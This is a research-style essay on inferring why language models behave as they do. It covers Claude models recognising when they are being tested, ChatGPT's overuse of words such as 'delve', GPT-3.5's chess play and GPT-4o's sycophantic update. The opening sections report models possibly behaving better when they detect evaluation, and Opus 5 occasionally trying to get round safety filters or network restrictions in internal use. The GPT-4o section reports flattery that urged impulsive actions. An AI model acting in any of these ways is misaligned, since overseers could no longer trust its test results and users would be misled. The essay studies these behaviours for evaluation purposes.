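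All of this could happen without the model trying to fool its testers. Anthropic found no features for deception or secrecy among those that grew, although it noted that the search was far from conclusive. It suspected that recognising a test simply makes the model's ethical principles more salient. Even then, tests would overstate how well the model behaves in situations where nothing makes those principles salient.

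### Which training caused the awareness?

Anthropic said it did not have a complete picture, but it expected the behaviour to be related to an expansion of its harmlessness training to cover behaviours broadly similar to some of those in the tests. Two other disclosures support this guess. The honeypots came from a distribution very similar to scenarios used in training, and a review of late training found the same kind of remarks, largely in high-stakes scenarios about the model's conduct. If training repeatedly rewards caution in contrived situations, a model could well learn to be more cautious when a situation seems contrived.

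The evidence is not enough to show that this happened. Anthropic described its new safety training only as updated specifications, revamped data pipelines and retooled algorithms. It did not give the number of these scenarios or their share of training, and it did not report training a version of the model without them, which would be the natural control.

Evidence from another developer makes reinforcement learning a more plausible source. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al.), published by OpenAI and Apollo Research in September 2025, reports that voiced awareness of being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during one experimental reinforcement-learning run. A tenfold rise within a single run is hard to attribute to new pretraining data. But this was one run on another company's model, and it can't show which rewards or scenarios were responsible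 in Claude. The training might also have made the model more inclined to state what it had already noticed.

### Later models

Willison recorded that in October 2025 Anthropic withheld the full results of its blackmail and related scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5. The model voiced awareness of being tested so often that Anthropic did not trust the results to represent real situations. In November, Anthropic repeated the dampening for Opus 4.5 on tests of deception and flattery. Dampening some directions made the model behave worse and dampening others made it behave better, while random directions sometimes had effects just as large. Anthropic judged that awareness was unlikely to have a severe effect on these tests. The large effects of random directions also show how much the 2025 findings depend on their controls.

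In February 2026, dampening modestly increased some forms of misconduct in Opus 4.6. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz notes Anthropic's caveat that the model can often tell tests from real use without saying so. He agrees with Anthropic that this is not yet distorting the results much, but predicts that later models will get better at telling the two apart and mention it less. Anthropic then found that dampening had a slightly larger but still modest effect on deception in Opus 4.7.

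Counting a model's remarks about being tested has become less informative. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary by hugobowne, Claude Mythos Preview made about 30 per cent more of them than Opus 4.6, but Anthropic attributed this mainly to more refusals and to how the model phrased them. In May, two measures disagreed about Opus 4.8. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that Anthropic found more voiced awareness than in Opus 4.7 or Mythos, while its automated audit tool indicated the opposite and Anthropic believed the tool was wrong. Anthropic relied instead on internal pilot use and on simulated environments that it thought the model could not distinguish from real ones.

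That belief is hard to check from outside. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimated the model's awareness of being tested, and that its graders came largely from the same family of models and might share the same blind spots. The paper claims that some conclusions are more confident than the methods allow, but not that the model is unsafe.

In June 2026 Anthropic described Mythos 5's awareness of being tested as significant and not always voiced. For Sonnet 5, released the same month, Anthropic reported that the model voiced such awareness far more than earlier models and that its internal activity largely separated tests from real use, but that the effects on behaviour had so far been only modest. These findings are compatible, because a model can represent the difference between tests and real use without acting on it.

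Monitoring real use provides a check that does not depend on dampening. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports the best scores yet on the automated audit, ahead of Mythos 5. However, when Anthropic monitored the model's work inside the company, it attempted to get round safety filters or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, at about the same rate as Mythos 5, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions. If the model behaved better only when tested, its audit score would improve without a visible improvement in use. The same would happen if the audit and the monitoring measured different kinds of misconduct, or if the rate in use was already too low for an improvement to show.

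## Why ChatGPT overused "delve": testing explanations on a different model

Anthropic could compare two checkpoints of its own closed model, but outsiders usually have to make such comparisons on an open model instead. A well-known example is the attempt to explain why ChatGPT overused the word "delve".

In 2023 and 2024, readers of scientific papers noticed that a few words had suddenly become much more common, and many suspected ChatGPT was the cause. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified these words systematically and asked why the model overused them. They wanted to explain the difference between ChatGPT and human writers, but they also found that the overused words changed from one version of ChatGPT to the next.

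### Finding the overused words

They started with 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of mostly biomedical papers, and calculated how often each word occurred per million words each year. About 7,300 words became significantly more common between 2020 and 2024. Some of these increases, such as that of "omicron", had an obvious cause. The two researchers worked down from the largest percentage increases, setting aside the words whose rise they could explain, until they had 50 that they could not.

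A word can also spike for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. "Mash", for example, became ten times as common, but ChatGPT is not known for overusing it. Juzek and Ward therefore took 10,000 abstracts from 2020, had GPT-3.5 summarise each one, then had it write a new abstract from the summary. This produced 9,953 abstracts, as the model did not respond to the rest. Of the 50 words, 21 were significantly more common in these abstracts than in the human originals. "Delves" had risen from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words in PubMed, and GPT-3.5 used it 183 times per million. The 21 words also include "intricate", "showcasing", "underscores" and "realm".

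When they repeated the exercise with the newer GPT-4o-mini, "delves" fell to 23 per million, while "underscore" rose from 18 to 1,365. They suggest that their method may have caused some of this, that OpenAI may have intervened, or that the people rating answers may have grown tired of some words.

### Six candidate causes

Juzek and Ward list several possible causes and stress that more than one may be at work.

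| Candidate cause | How it could produce the habit | What outsiders lack |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | The words are as common in the training text as in the output | The list of documents |
| Fine-tuning data | The example answers overuse the words | The examples and the order of the training steps |
| Architecture | The design of the network favours certain words | Versions of the model that differ only in design |
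| Algorithms | A procedure such as splitting text into tokens favours certain words | Versions that differ in one algorithm |
| Genre of the prompt | The model associates scientific writing with these words | The genres it saw in training |
| Human feedback | Raters prefer answers that contain the words | Who the raters were and which answers they chose |

Some of these explanations would leave part of the question unanswered. If a request for scientific writing triggers "delve", we still need to know why the model associates the two, and a fault in the architecture would not explain why the model overuses these 21 words rather than others.

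OpenAI could examine its own training data and rater choices, as it later did when its GPT-5 models kept mentioning goblins, but Juzek and Ward could only look for indirect evidence.

### Word frequencies in likely training text

If ChatGPT had copied the word frequencies in its training data, these words would be common in the kinds of text it probably learned from. Juzek and Ward checked four collections: PubMed, abstracts from the preprint site arXiv, a corpus of mostly news text, and Wikipedia. "Delves" occurred between 0.3 and 3.2 times per million words in these collections, compared with 183 in GPT-3.5's abstracts. "Intricate" occurred at most 18 times per million words, compared with 163 in GPT-3.5's abstracts.

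Most of the words were far more common in the generated abstracts than in any of the four collections. The paper says this of all the words, but "boasts", "realm", "surpasses" and "surpassing" were each more common in at least one collection than in the generated abstracts. Training data remains a simple explanation for those four words.

The comparison suggests that pretraining alone probably did not cause the overuse of "delve", because a model that imitated human abstracts would use the word about as rarely as they do. Other text could still have contributed. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), which studies a different verbal habit, suggests that advertising copy and motivational posts may have encouraged that habit, but acknowledges that nobody has measured this. None of the four collections contains much writing of that kind.

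Another popular theory was that "delve" is common in Nigerian English and reached ChatGPT through raters in Africa. Juzek and Ward found no support for it in a collection covering many varieties of English. But this was a weak test, because the collection had only about a million words for most varieties. If a word normally occurs once or twice per million words, a sample that size might contain only a handful of examples from a variety that used it three times as often.

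### Entropy before and after post-training

To test architecture and algorithms as explanations, Juzek and Ward wanted a model with several released versions that differed in only one respect, but no developer offered one. The closest they found was Llama 2, which Meta had released as a base model and a chat model. The two share an architecture, but only the chat model was fine-tuned and trained with human feedback.

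They gave both versions the human abstracts and the GPT-3.5 abstracts and calculated a per-word entropy, which they interpret as how "surprised" a model is by a text. The usual measure of surprise is

H = −(1/L) Σ log p(xᵢ),

where L is the number of words and p(xᵢ) is the probability the model assigned to word i after reading the words before it. A lower value means that the text is closer to what the model would have predicted. They repeated the test on newer Llama models.

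| Model | Human text | ChatGPT text | ChatGPT minus human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 1.616 | 1.633 | 0.017 |
| Llama 2, chat | 1.051 | 0.886 | −0.165 |
| Llama 3, base | 1.862 | 1.928 | 0.066 |
| Llama 3, chat | 1.174 | 1.165 | −0.009 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 1.854 | 1.838 | −0.016 |
| Llama 3.1, chat | 1.731 | 1.653 | −0.078 |

Human text and ChatGPT's text were about equally predictable to the base version of Llama 2, but ChatGPT's text was more predictable to the chat version. Both versions have the same architecture, so something in post-training probably caused the change. The effect was much smaller in the newer models. Post-training lowered the value for ChatGPT's text by 0.182 more than for human text in Llama 2, but by only 0.075 more in Llama 3 and 0.062 more in Llama 3.1.

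This does not isolate the effect of preference training, because Llama 2's post-training also included supervised fine-tuning on example answers. If those answers had a style like ChatGPT's, the chat model could have learned it before preference training began.

The result is also very weak evidence about "delve". Juzek and Ward acknowledge that they can't be sure the 21 words caused the difference, and a rough calculation suggests that the words could not have caused much of it. Together they make up about 1,100 of every million words in the generated abstracts. Even if post-training had made each of them 22,000 times as probable, lowering its surprise by about 10, the average surprise over the whole text would have fallen by only 0.011. Nearly all of the extra 0.182 must come from other features of ChatGPT's prose.

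It is also unclear which measure Juzek and Ward calculated. The formula printed in the paper multiplies each logarithm by p(xᵢ). Applied to the words of a text, it can't give an average above about 0.53, but every reported value is higher. They may have calculated the usual measure, or how spread out the model's predictions were before each word. The second would be weaker evidence, because a chat model's predictions can be less spread out in general without favouring ChatGPT's wording.

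### Do people prefer these words?

Human feedback can be the cause only if raters preferred answers containing the overused words. Juzek and Ward suspect that hurried raters may have treated an impressive word as a sign of good content, since spotting a word takes less time than judging an argument.

In the first experiment, 201 participants in India chose between two abstracts for the same paper, one with at least three of the overused words and one with none. The results were inconclusive. Participants showed no significant preference overall, but they preferred the abstract without the words when the other one's first sentence contained "delve". By 2024 "delve" had become a well-known sign of machine writing, an association raters in 2022 would not have had, so the experiment can't recreate the conditions under which OpenAI trained GPT-3.5.

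*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) tried again with a better design. The study first gave the opening halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts to the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.2, a model with 3 billion weights, and had each write the rest. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 occurrences per million words in the base model to 51.4 in the instruct model, and "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9. Of 32 words that earlier studies had associated with AI writing, 28 were more common in the instruct model. Llama 3.2 therefore shares much of ChatGPT's vocabulary and is a reasonable stand-in for it on this point. The list also included "radar", apparently because a few of the abstracts were about radar. The percentage increases for individual words are less reliable, since 0.6 per million in a sample of 2.3 million words amounts to one or two occurrences.

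Next they had the instruct model write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. They removed every version that contained any of the original 21 words, to avoid the backlash against "delve". Each remaining version's score was the sum of its words' percentage increases from the base model to the instruct model, divided by 1,000. They chose 30 pairs of versions with similar lengths but very different scores, averaging 7.2 for the versions rich in suspect words and 1.7 for the others.

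The researchers recruited 400 participants, 90 per cent from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, to resemble the people technology companies often hire for this work. After excluding 187 participants, mostly for failing attention checks, they had 4,039 ratings. Participants chose the text with more suspect words 52.4 per cent of the time.

Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, but their test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, even though each participant gave up to 20 of them and all concerned the same 30 pairs. They also ran a regression that takes this into account, which estimated the preference at 0.524 with a z-value of 33.2. That z-value seems to test whether the preference differs from zero, but the relevant comparison is with 0.5, the value expected if people choose at random. The reported figures imply a standard error of about 0.016, so the 95 per cent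 interval runs from about 0.49 to 0.56 and includes 0.5. The experiment therefore suggests a preference but does not firmly establish one.

#### Could a 52 per cent preference matter?

A slight preference could still have a large effect, because training can amplify it. In a common model of preference training, the probability that people choose text A over text B is

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp[−(r(A) − r(B))]),

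where r is the reward. A preference of 52.4 per cent corresponds to a difference in reward of 0.096. If training then maximises the reward with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model, the odds of writing A instead of B are eventually multiplied by exp(0.096/β). With β at 0.1 the odds rise 2.6 times, and with β at 0.02 they rise about 120 times. Juzek and Ward mention earlier work on bold type and emoji in which subtle preferences had substantial effects on models.

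So the small size of the preference does not count against human feedback as a cause. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how strongly its training amplified such preferences, and Juzek and Ward did not train a model on their ratings to see whether the words became more common. Participants also compared whole texts that differed in many words, so the experiment can't show how much any one word contributed to the preference. They chose the high-scoring text only 46.6 per cent of the time when it contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase in Llama. That is the opposite of what we would expect if human feedback caused the increase, unless "nuanced" had acquired a bad reputation, as "delve" had. The second experiment provides no evidence about "delve" itself, because the researchers had removed it.

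### Base and instruct models

Juzek and Ward's comparison of Llama models, like Sun and colleagues', can show that a habit grew after pretraining, but not at which stage of post-training. Juzek and Ward attribute the change in Llama mainly to human feedback, but only because they know of no evidence that the other differences, such as instruction tuning, cause word overuse.

Some developers now publish a checkpoint after each training stage. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses several such model families, including OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI. OLMo 2 has public checkpoints from after pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO, which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers) and a final round of reinforcement learning. OLMo 3 also has versions that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. If "delve"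 became common only in the DPO checkpoint, human or model preferences would be a much more likely cause.

An open model that overuses "delve" might have learned the habit from ChatGPT. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the fine-tuning data for OLMo 3's instruct version draws partly on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. If a researcher found the habit in that model, it might therefore be a copy, which would not show how ChatGPT acquired it.

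Results from base models also suggest that post-training may not be the only cause. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) measured 24 features of style in 13 models, and 7 of the models used "delve into" more than ten times as often as the baseline. The base version of a small OLMo model diverged on 18 features, and its instruction-tuned version diverged on 22. The average amplification was far greater after tuning, so post-training may mostly strengthen tendencies from pretraining.

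Post-training can also have opposite effects at different companies. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) counted em dashes, another supposed sign of AI writing. The base version of Llama 3.1 used 0.49 per thousand words and the instruct version used none, while an OpenAI model used 14.03. The decline in Llama could be chance, since 0.49 represents four dashes, but the gap between Llama and the OpenAI model is far too large to be chance. Someone who used Llama to study OpenAI's em dashes might conclude that post-training removes them.

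### Measuring whether a stand-in is informative

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, proposed ways to measure how well findings from one model carry over to another. Their main test used 3,270 true-or-false questions, each about a short passage. For a question x, a model's log-odds are

ℓ(x) = log P(true) − log P(false).

This is positive if the model favours "true", and its size shows how strongly. An outsider can calculate it for a closed model if the provider returns log-probabilities. Agreement between a stand-in S and a target T on the answers is then

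F(pred) = r²(ℓ_S, ℓ_T),

where r² is the squared correlation across all the questions. It is 1 if one model's log-odds predict the other's perfectly in a straight line, and 0 if they are unrelated.

Two models can agree on an answer for different reasons. To find out which parts of the input mattered, Chlenski and colleagues deleted one sentence at a time and recorded the change,

Δℓ(x, i) = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x without sentence i).

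Agreement on what drives the answers is

F(attr) = r²(Δℓ_S, Δℓ_T).

Between open and closed models, the median was 0.669 for answers and 0.404 for the effects of deleting sentences. Values ranged from 0.097 to 0.845 for answers and from 0.031 to 0.555 for deletions, so a researcher can't assume that a typical open model is an adequate substitute for a closed one. The closed group also included two large Llama models that the researchers lacked the computing capacity to run themselves, so the medians cover more than GPT and Gemini.

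Across all pairs of models, the median correlation was 0.718 for answers and 0.451 for deletions. Part of this gap arises because two models that get most questions right will have correlated log-odds, simply because both are positive for true statements and negative for false ones. The gap therefore overstates how much more the models agree on answers than on the reasons for them. Among questions whose correct answer was "true", the medians were 0.498 and 0.428, and among those whose answer was "false", the gap vanished. The more robust finding is that the models agreed only moderately on what drives the answers. Noise does not explain this, since repeated measurements agreed at 0.913 or better.

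Two models with similar attention patterns may still rely on different parts of a prompt. Attention, the mechanism that determines how much a model draws on each earlier word, followed very similar patterns in the open models, with a median agreement of 0.904. But the average attention a stand-in gave a sentence explained almost none of the effect that deleting the sentence had on a closed model (a median r² of 0.001).

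Chlenski and colleagues also tested how well Qwen 2.5, an open model with 14 billion weights, could stand in for GPT-4o. For the third of prompts where one sentence strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen correctly identified the sentence that most influenced GPT-4o 82 per cent of the time. Choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question was right 63 per cent of the time. For the other prompts, Qwen's success rate was 47 per cent. A stand-in may therefore be much more informative about some prompts than about others.

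Even an earlier or later model from the same company may be a poor stand-in for some purposes. On a harder reasoning test, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 agreed closely on their answers (0.840), but replacing the system prompt changed the two models in ways that hardly matched (0.095).

Chlenski and colleagues could not test any Claude or GPT-5 model, because those models do not return log-probabilities to users. They also tested only multiple-choice tasks, so the results don't show whether Llama is a good stand-in for ChatGPT for writing abstracts. A direct check would compare how two models' probabilities for "delves" and "examines" change when someone edits the notes for the abstract, but this too would require log-probabilities from the closed model.

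### A writing habit that the stand-ins lacked

Chinese readers complain that chatbots overuse the Mandarin construction *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y"), often to reject something nobody had suggested. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) gave 1,061 Chinese prompts to five commercial models and 12 open checkpoints from five model families, then counted how often each used the construction.

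| Source | Uses per 10,000 Chinese characters |
|---|---|
| Human reference texts | 0.942 |
| Five commercial models | 2.38 to 8.68 |
| Twelve open checkpoints | 0 to 1.41 |

Ten of the open checkpoints were below 0.5, so most of them used the construction less than people did. The human figure is approximate because it comes from only 38 examples and the human writers were answering different prompts.

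Peng and colleagues used the open checkpoints to look for the training stages that increase use of the construction. All five model families used it more after supervised fine-tuning, and the two with a DPO checkpoint used it more again after DPO. The second increase is consistent with Juzek and Ward's suspicion that human feedback contributes, but the first suggests that supervised fine-tuning, which they had largely set aside, also contributes.

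The increases were small and partly depended on how the researchers counted. When they excluded answers that had hit the length limit, the rise in OLMo 2 after supervised fine-tuning became a fall. They also searched the public preference data used to train two of the model families. In OLMo 2's data, 253 of 376,910 preferred answers contained the construction, compared with 200 of the same number of rejected answers. After adjusting for answer length and the share of Chinese text, they found an odds ratio of 1.04, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.29. In the other dataset the odds ratio was 0.95, and the interval again included 1. The preference data therefore offer little evidence that raters favoured the construction itself.

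Stronger support came from reward models, which predict human preferences and can supply the reward in training. Peng and colleagues tested five, and three of them scored "not X, but Y" higher than the reordered "Y, not X" in 68 to 77 per cent of comparisons, excluding ties. The researchers had classed the correction in every comparison as unneeded, usually because nothing had suggested X or the answer had already ruled it out. A language model trained with such a reward model could well pick up the habit. It is unknown whether any of the five commercial developers trained their models this way.

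The open models differed from the commercial ones in more than access. All the open checkpoints had about 7 or 8 billion weights, and one family specialised in mathematics. Some dated from 2024, while the commercial models dated from 2026. Three of the five commercial models came from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, which have published the weights of many of their models. Size, age or the amount of Chinese training data could explain the gap just as well as a difference in preference training. A larger and more recent open model might have been a better stand-in.

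The largest increase at any stage of the open models' training was 0.165 per 10,000 characters, while the commercial models' rates ranged from 1.10 to 3.13. Post-training at the commercial developers may have had the same kind of effect, but many times larger, or something else may have caused the overuse. The open checkpoints don't show which explanation is right, because none of them came close to the commercial models' rates.

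## Chess in GPT-3.5: a puzzle and one published sentence about training data

GPT-3.5's chess puzzled outsiders, as did its overuse of "delve". For chess, OpenAI did publish one sentence about training data, but that sentence is about GPT-4.

In September 2023, users found that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a completion model, could play whole games of chess at the level of a good amateur. OpenAI's chat models played much worse, including GPT-4, which was generally stronger. In November 2024, a blogger who writes as Dynomight tested a wider range of models, some of them open, and published two posts trying to explain the gap.

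### How well the models played

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. If A and B have ratings R(A) and R(B), A's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half, is

E = 1/(1 + 10^[(R(B) − R(A))/400]).

A lead of 400 points therefore gives an expected score of 0.91.

One early tester had gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct play 150 games against Stockfish, a chess program whose strength users can lower, and 30 against GPT-4. The tester put the model's rating at about 1800 and found that 99.7 per cent of its roughly 8,000 moves were legal. If the errors fell at random, about one in nine 40-move games would contain an attempted illegal move.

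The prompts in these early tests looked like game records. Carlini, a computer scientist, began his with a header that named the players as Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen, rated 2900 and 2800. The first move followed, and the model supplied the next one. After each exchange he sent the whole record again. He played a few dozen games, reaching positions that he said had never occurred online, and the model still played remarkably well. The model probably hadn't just memorised games, though Carlini could not search its training data to check.

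The chat models also had some skill at chess. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* estimated ChatGPT's rating at around 1000 with a suitable prompt, and found that its moves were consistently legal until 20 or 30 moves into a game. Another user, who sent ChatGPT the full list of moves every turn, reached a rating of 1402 after 19 games on Chess.com. These ratings come from different opponents and player pools, so they show only roughly how far ChatGPT was from 1800.

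Dynomight's comparison covered many more models under one prompt, which told each to be a chess grandmaster, use standard notation and choose the next move. According to Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024), gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was the one surprise, and could compete with Stockfish on low settings. Dynomight restricted the open models to legal moves, but gave the OpenAI models up to ten tries to produce one before playing a random legal move for them.

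Allowing ten tries per move can hide many illegal attempts. If each try is legal with probability q, and the tries are independent, all ten fail with probability (1 − q)¹⁰. A model whose attempts are illegal half the time would need a random replacement only about once in a thousand turns. The test therefore measured how good a model's legal moves were and gave little evidence of whether it could keep track of the board. The retries make the poor results more striking, because most of the models lost badly even with this help, but they also make the results hard to compare with tests in which an illegal move loses the game. *Rauno's Shortform*, a discussion thread on these results, notes that many of GPT-4's losses in one comparison came from illegal moves.

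### Data, chat training, architecture or a hidden engine

Better chess data would explain why an OpenAI model played well and the open models did not. In *Debunking the Chessboard*, an earlier set of tests, Mathieu Acher left out open models such as Llama 2 because he doubted that their developers had trained them on chess games. But data alone does not explain why OpenAI's chat models did badly, unless OpenAI had trained them on different games.

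Damage from chat training would explain that second gap. The user who publicised the discovery in 2023 had earlier reported that GPT could not play chess, and now blamed the human-feedback training of the chat models. But gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was not a purely pretrained model. Hackaday points out that OpenAI describes it as similar to InstructGPT, which had learned from human ratings. So human feedback does not in general destroy the ability to play chess, and if post-training was responsible, the cause must be something more specific to chat. The thread on *Rauno's Shortform* also records a smaller gap between base and chat versions in other model families, though chat training can do little damage if the base model already plays badly.

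Hackaday suggested that instruct models do better because their training prepares them for instructions. This doesn't explain the difference, since developers train chat models to follow instructions too.

There was never much evidence that architecture explained the difference, because nobody outside OpenAI could match a difference in design to a difference in play. Ordinary transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, can also learn to play chess very well. Researchers have trained them on positions evaluated by the chess engine Stockfish, and the largest played at grandmaster level against humans without searching through possible continuations. Strong play therefore doesn't require an unusual design, although some feature of the weaker models' designs could still have held them back.

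Some readers suspected OpenAI was cheating. In *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, one suggested that OpenAI had treated chess as a benchmark worth winning and handled it specially in this model but not in later ones. Another thought the model recognised chess and passed the moves to a chess engine. A third pointed to a code change that had added chess tests, but this only shows that somebody wanted to measure how well models played chess.

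The way the model lost is better evidence that it wasn't using a chess engine. One tester noticed that after the model made a bad move, it could often predict how Stockfish would exploit the mistake. An engine that could predict the reply would have avoided the mistake, whereas a text predictor writes each move without first working out what follows. An engine would also not be expected to produce illegal moves, and OpenAI had little reason to build one into an old-style model that it kept mainly for existing customers.

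No known observation rules out a milder version of the theory, in which OpenAI trained a small set of extra weights on chess and switched them on whenever a prompt looked like a game. The system would still make a language model's mistakes and be sensitive to wording. But nothing supports this version, and ordinary training on game records would produce the same behaviour.

### Changing the prompt

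Dynomight's second post tested whether the chat models could do better. In *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, a note on that post, Willison (2024) reports that GPT-4o came almost level with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct when the prompt included three examples of a game position with a valid next move and had the model repeat all the previous moves before adding its own. Dynomight also found that fine-tuning models on chess moves helped. Best of AI's summary of the post (2024) adds that none of these methods produced a model that fully matched gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

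These results matter because the claim that a model cannot play chess covers every possible prompt. Failures under one prompt cannot prove it, however many there are, but one clear success refutes it, provided that the prompt did not supply the ability. Three examples are too few to teach even the rules, let alone how to beat an opponent, so GPT-4o must have learned chess during training and failed to use it under the plain prompt. Repeating the game adds no information, since the moves were already in the prompt. It may help because the next move then comes directly after an unbroken record of moves, as it would in a database of games.

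Fine-tuning is weaker evidence on this point because it changes the weights and could in principle teach the model something new. Willison also found the prompt experiments more convincing.

But GPT-4o is a later model than GPT-3.5, so its recovery does not show how much chess ability the GPT-3.5 chat model retained. An experiment from June 2024 comes closer to showing this. In *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, Chapman (2024) fine-tuned gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat model, to play chess. It played much better when the preceding moves were given as a single block than when they were split into conversation turns. Both versions started from the same model, so pretraining data and architecture cannot explain the difference. An auditor who tried only the conversational format would have badly underestimated the model's ability, even after fine-tuning it.

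The most likely explanation for the gap between the instruct and chat models is therefore that the chat format made existing knowledge harder to use. It is unclear why. Chat training may have changed how the model continues a game record, or the format may break up a record that the model had seen whole in pretraining. A researcher could tell these explanations apart by running the chat model on a bare game record, without the markers that divide a conversation into turns, but OpenAI's chat interface does not allow this. The part of the gap that no prompt closed could also be a real loss of ability.

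Base models can have the opposite problem. A commenter on *Rauno's Shortform* observed that people do not usually test them with instructions. Some of the open base models might have played better if Dynomight had given them a game to continue instead of telling them to be a grandmaster.

### "Elo 1800 or higher"

OpenAI had published the relevant information almost a year before readers were debating these theories. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and used chess puzzles as one of three kinds of task. In an appendix on the puzzles, they mention that GPT-4's pretraining data contained chess games in Portable Game Notation, the standard text format for recording games, and that "only games with players of Elo 1800 or higher were included in pretraining".

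The sentence confirms that OpenAI selected chess games by the strength of the players, rather than just collecting whatever chess was on the internet. Until then, it was only a guess that a developer of general-purpose models would curate chess data. Willison took the sentence to explain why no other company's model had shown any talent for chess. That is plausible, but it also requires that the other companies had not done the same, which the sentence does not establish.

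The sentence also does not describe GPT-3.5. Burns and colleagues say that the models they studied share GPT-4's pretraining dataset, and they explicitly exclude GPT-3.5 from that series. OpenAI could have reused the games for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which appeared about six months after GPT-4, but it has not said that it did. A reader commenting on Hackaday's article recalled that "that specific model" had trained on millions of games above some rating, but could not find the source. If the reader was thinking of this appendix, they attributed the disclosure to the wrong model and added the number of games.

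OpenAI did not give the number of games, so the sentence could describe a thousand or a hundred million. It also does not specify how often each game appeared in training. A higher threshold leaves fewer games, so selection could have raised the quality of the data while reducing its quantity.

It is probably a coincidence that the threshold and the model's estimated strength are both 1800. The threshold is the lowest rating allowed, so the average player in the data was stronger than that, and a model that imitated the players perfectly would be too. The published sentence also does not specify a rating system, and the same player can have quite different ratings on a chess website and in tournaments.

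The disclosure also does not explain the difference between the instruct and chat models. If anything, it makes data a less complete explanation, because GPT-4 is the model known to have been trained on the games, and its chat version played worse than the instruct model. Good data may have been necessary, but it was clearly not enough to make a model play well in conversation.

Later results weaken Willison's contrast between OpenAI and everyone else. The Spectator reported on an August 2025 tournament between general-purpose models, in which OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4. The models opened soundly and made serious errors later. Training on many games could explain this, because openings recur and later positions mostly do not, but so could losing track of the board as a game goes on. *LLM CHESS*, by Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, ranked more than 50 models against an opponent that moves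 at random. It measured the quality and the legality of moves separately, which made it easier to tell weak play from confusion about the board.

### Training on known games

To find out how the choice of training games affects a model's play, a researcher has to train models on different collections and compare them. One developer trained small models on 16 million games from the chess site Lichess, on games generated by Stockfish, and on mixtures of the two. The model trained only on Stockfish's games played 100 to 200 points better. Stronger games seem to produce a stronger model, but the developer tested the models against Stockfish, which may have favoured the one trained on its style of play. The Stockfish collection also included some games against an opponent making random moves, so it differed in variety as well as strength.

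The makers of another chess model reported that training on long games instead of short ones raised its rating by 350 points, and that it reached 1788 when given ten tries per move. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) calculates different ratings with the standard formula, and notes that the published ones depend on a constant the makers did not disclose. Ratings near 1800 may therefore not be comparable, even in research on open chess models.

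In the same study, the researchers trained their own models, each with 25 million weights, on pairs of a position and the best move. They trained one on 13.3 million puzzle positions and another on 54,681 positions from games that Stockfish had played against weaker versions of itself. They removed every test position from the puzzle data, so a correct answer cannot be a memory of that exact position. Carlini could only judge whether this was true of his test from what he knew of games online. By the published totals, the second model was trained on each of its positions about 12 times as often as the first, so a difference between them could come from repetition as well as from the kind of position.

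*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) separates the stages of training. The researchers pretrained their models on fast games played on Lichess in 2022, then used supervised fine-tuning on 33,000 puzzles spread evenly across ratings from 800 to 2400. For reinforcement learning, they used 62,300 puzzles, 70 per cent of them from the two easiest of five groups. They tested the models on each group separately, including 320 puzzles rated above 2400, higher than any in the fine-tuning data. Because they know what each stage contained, they can check whether success on the hardest puzzles appears after pretraining, after fine-tuning or only after reinforcement learning.

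However, all of this post-training consisted of chess. The suspicion about GPT-3.5 was that training on conversation had made chess knowledge harder for the model to use. To test that, researchers would have to take a model pretrained on known games, train one copy on conversations and another on an equal amount of plain text, and have both continue the same game records.

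## GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025: a disclosed cause and a test on open models

OpenAI's explanation in spring 2025 came within about a week and concerned the model that users were complaining about, unlike its sentence about chess data.

### The update and the rollback

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. The company expected a fairly subtle change and did not announce it. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they seemed to want to hear. Its replies flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the sycophancy, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24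 hours.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short account from the same week, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI published a much fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2. In a note on that post with the same title, Willison (2025) recalled that he had found the short account "relatively thin". He also wrote that he had been very suspicious of ChatGPT's new memory feature, which lets the model draw on a user's earlier conversations.

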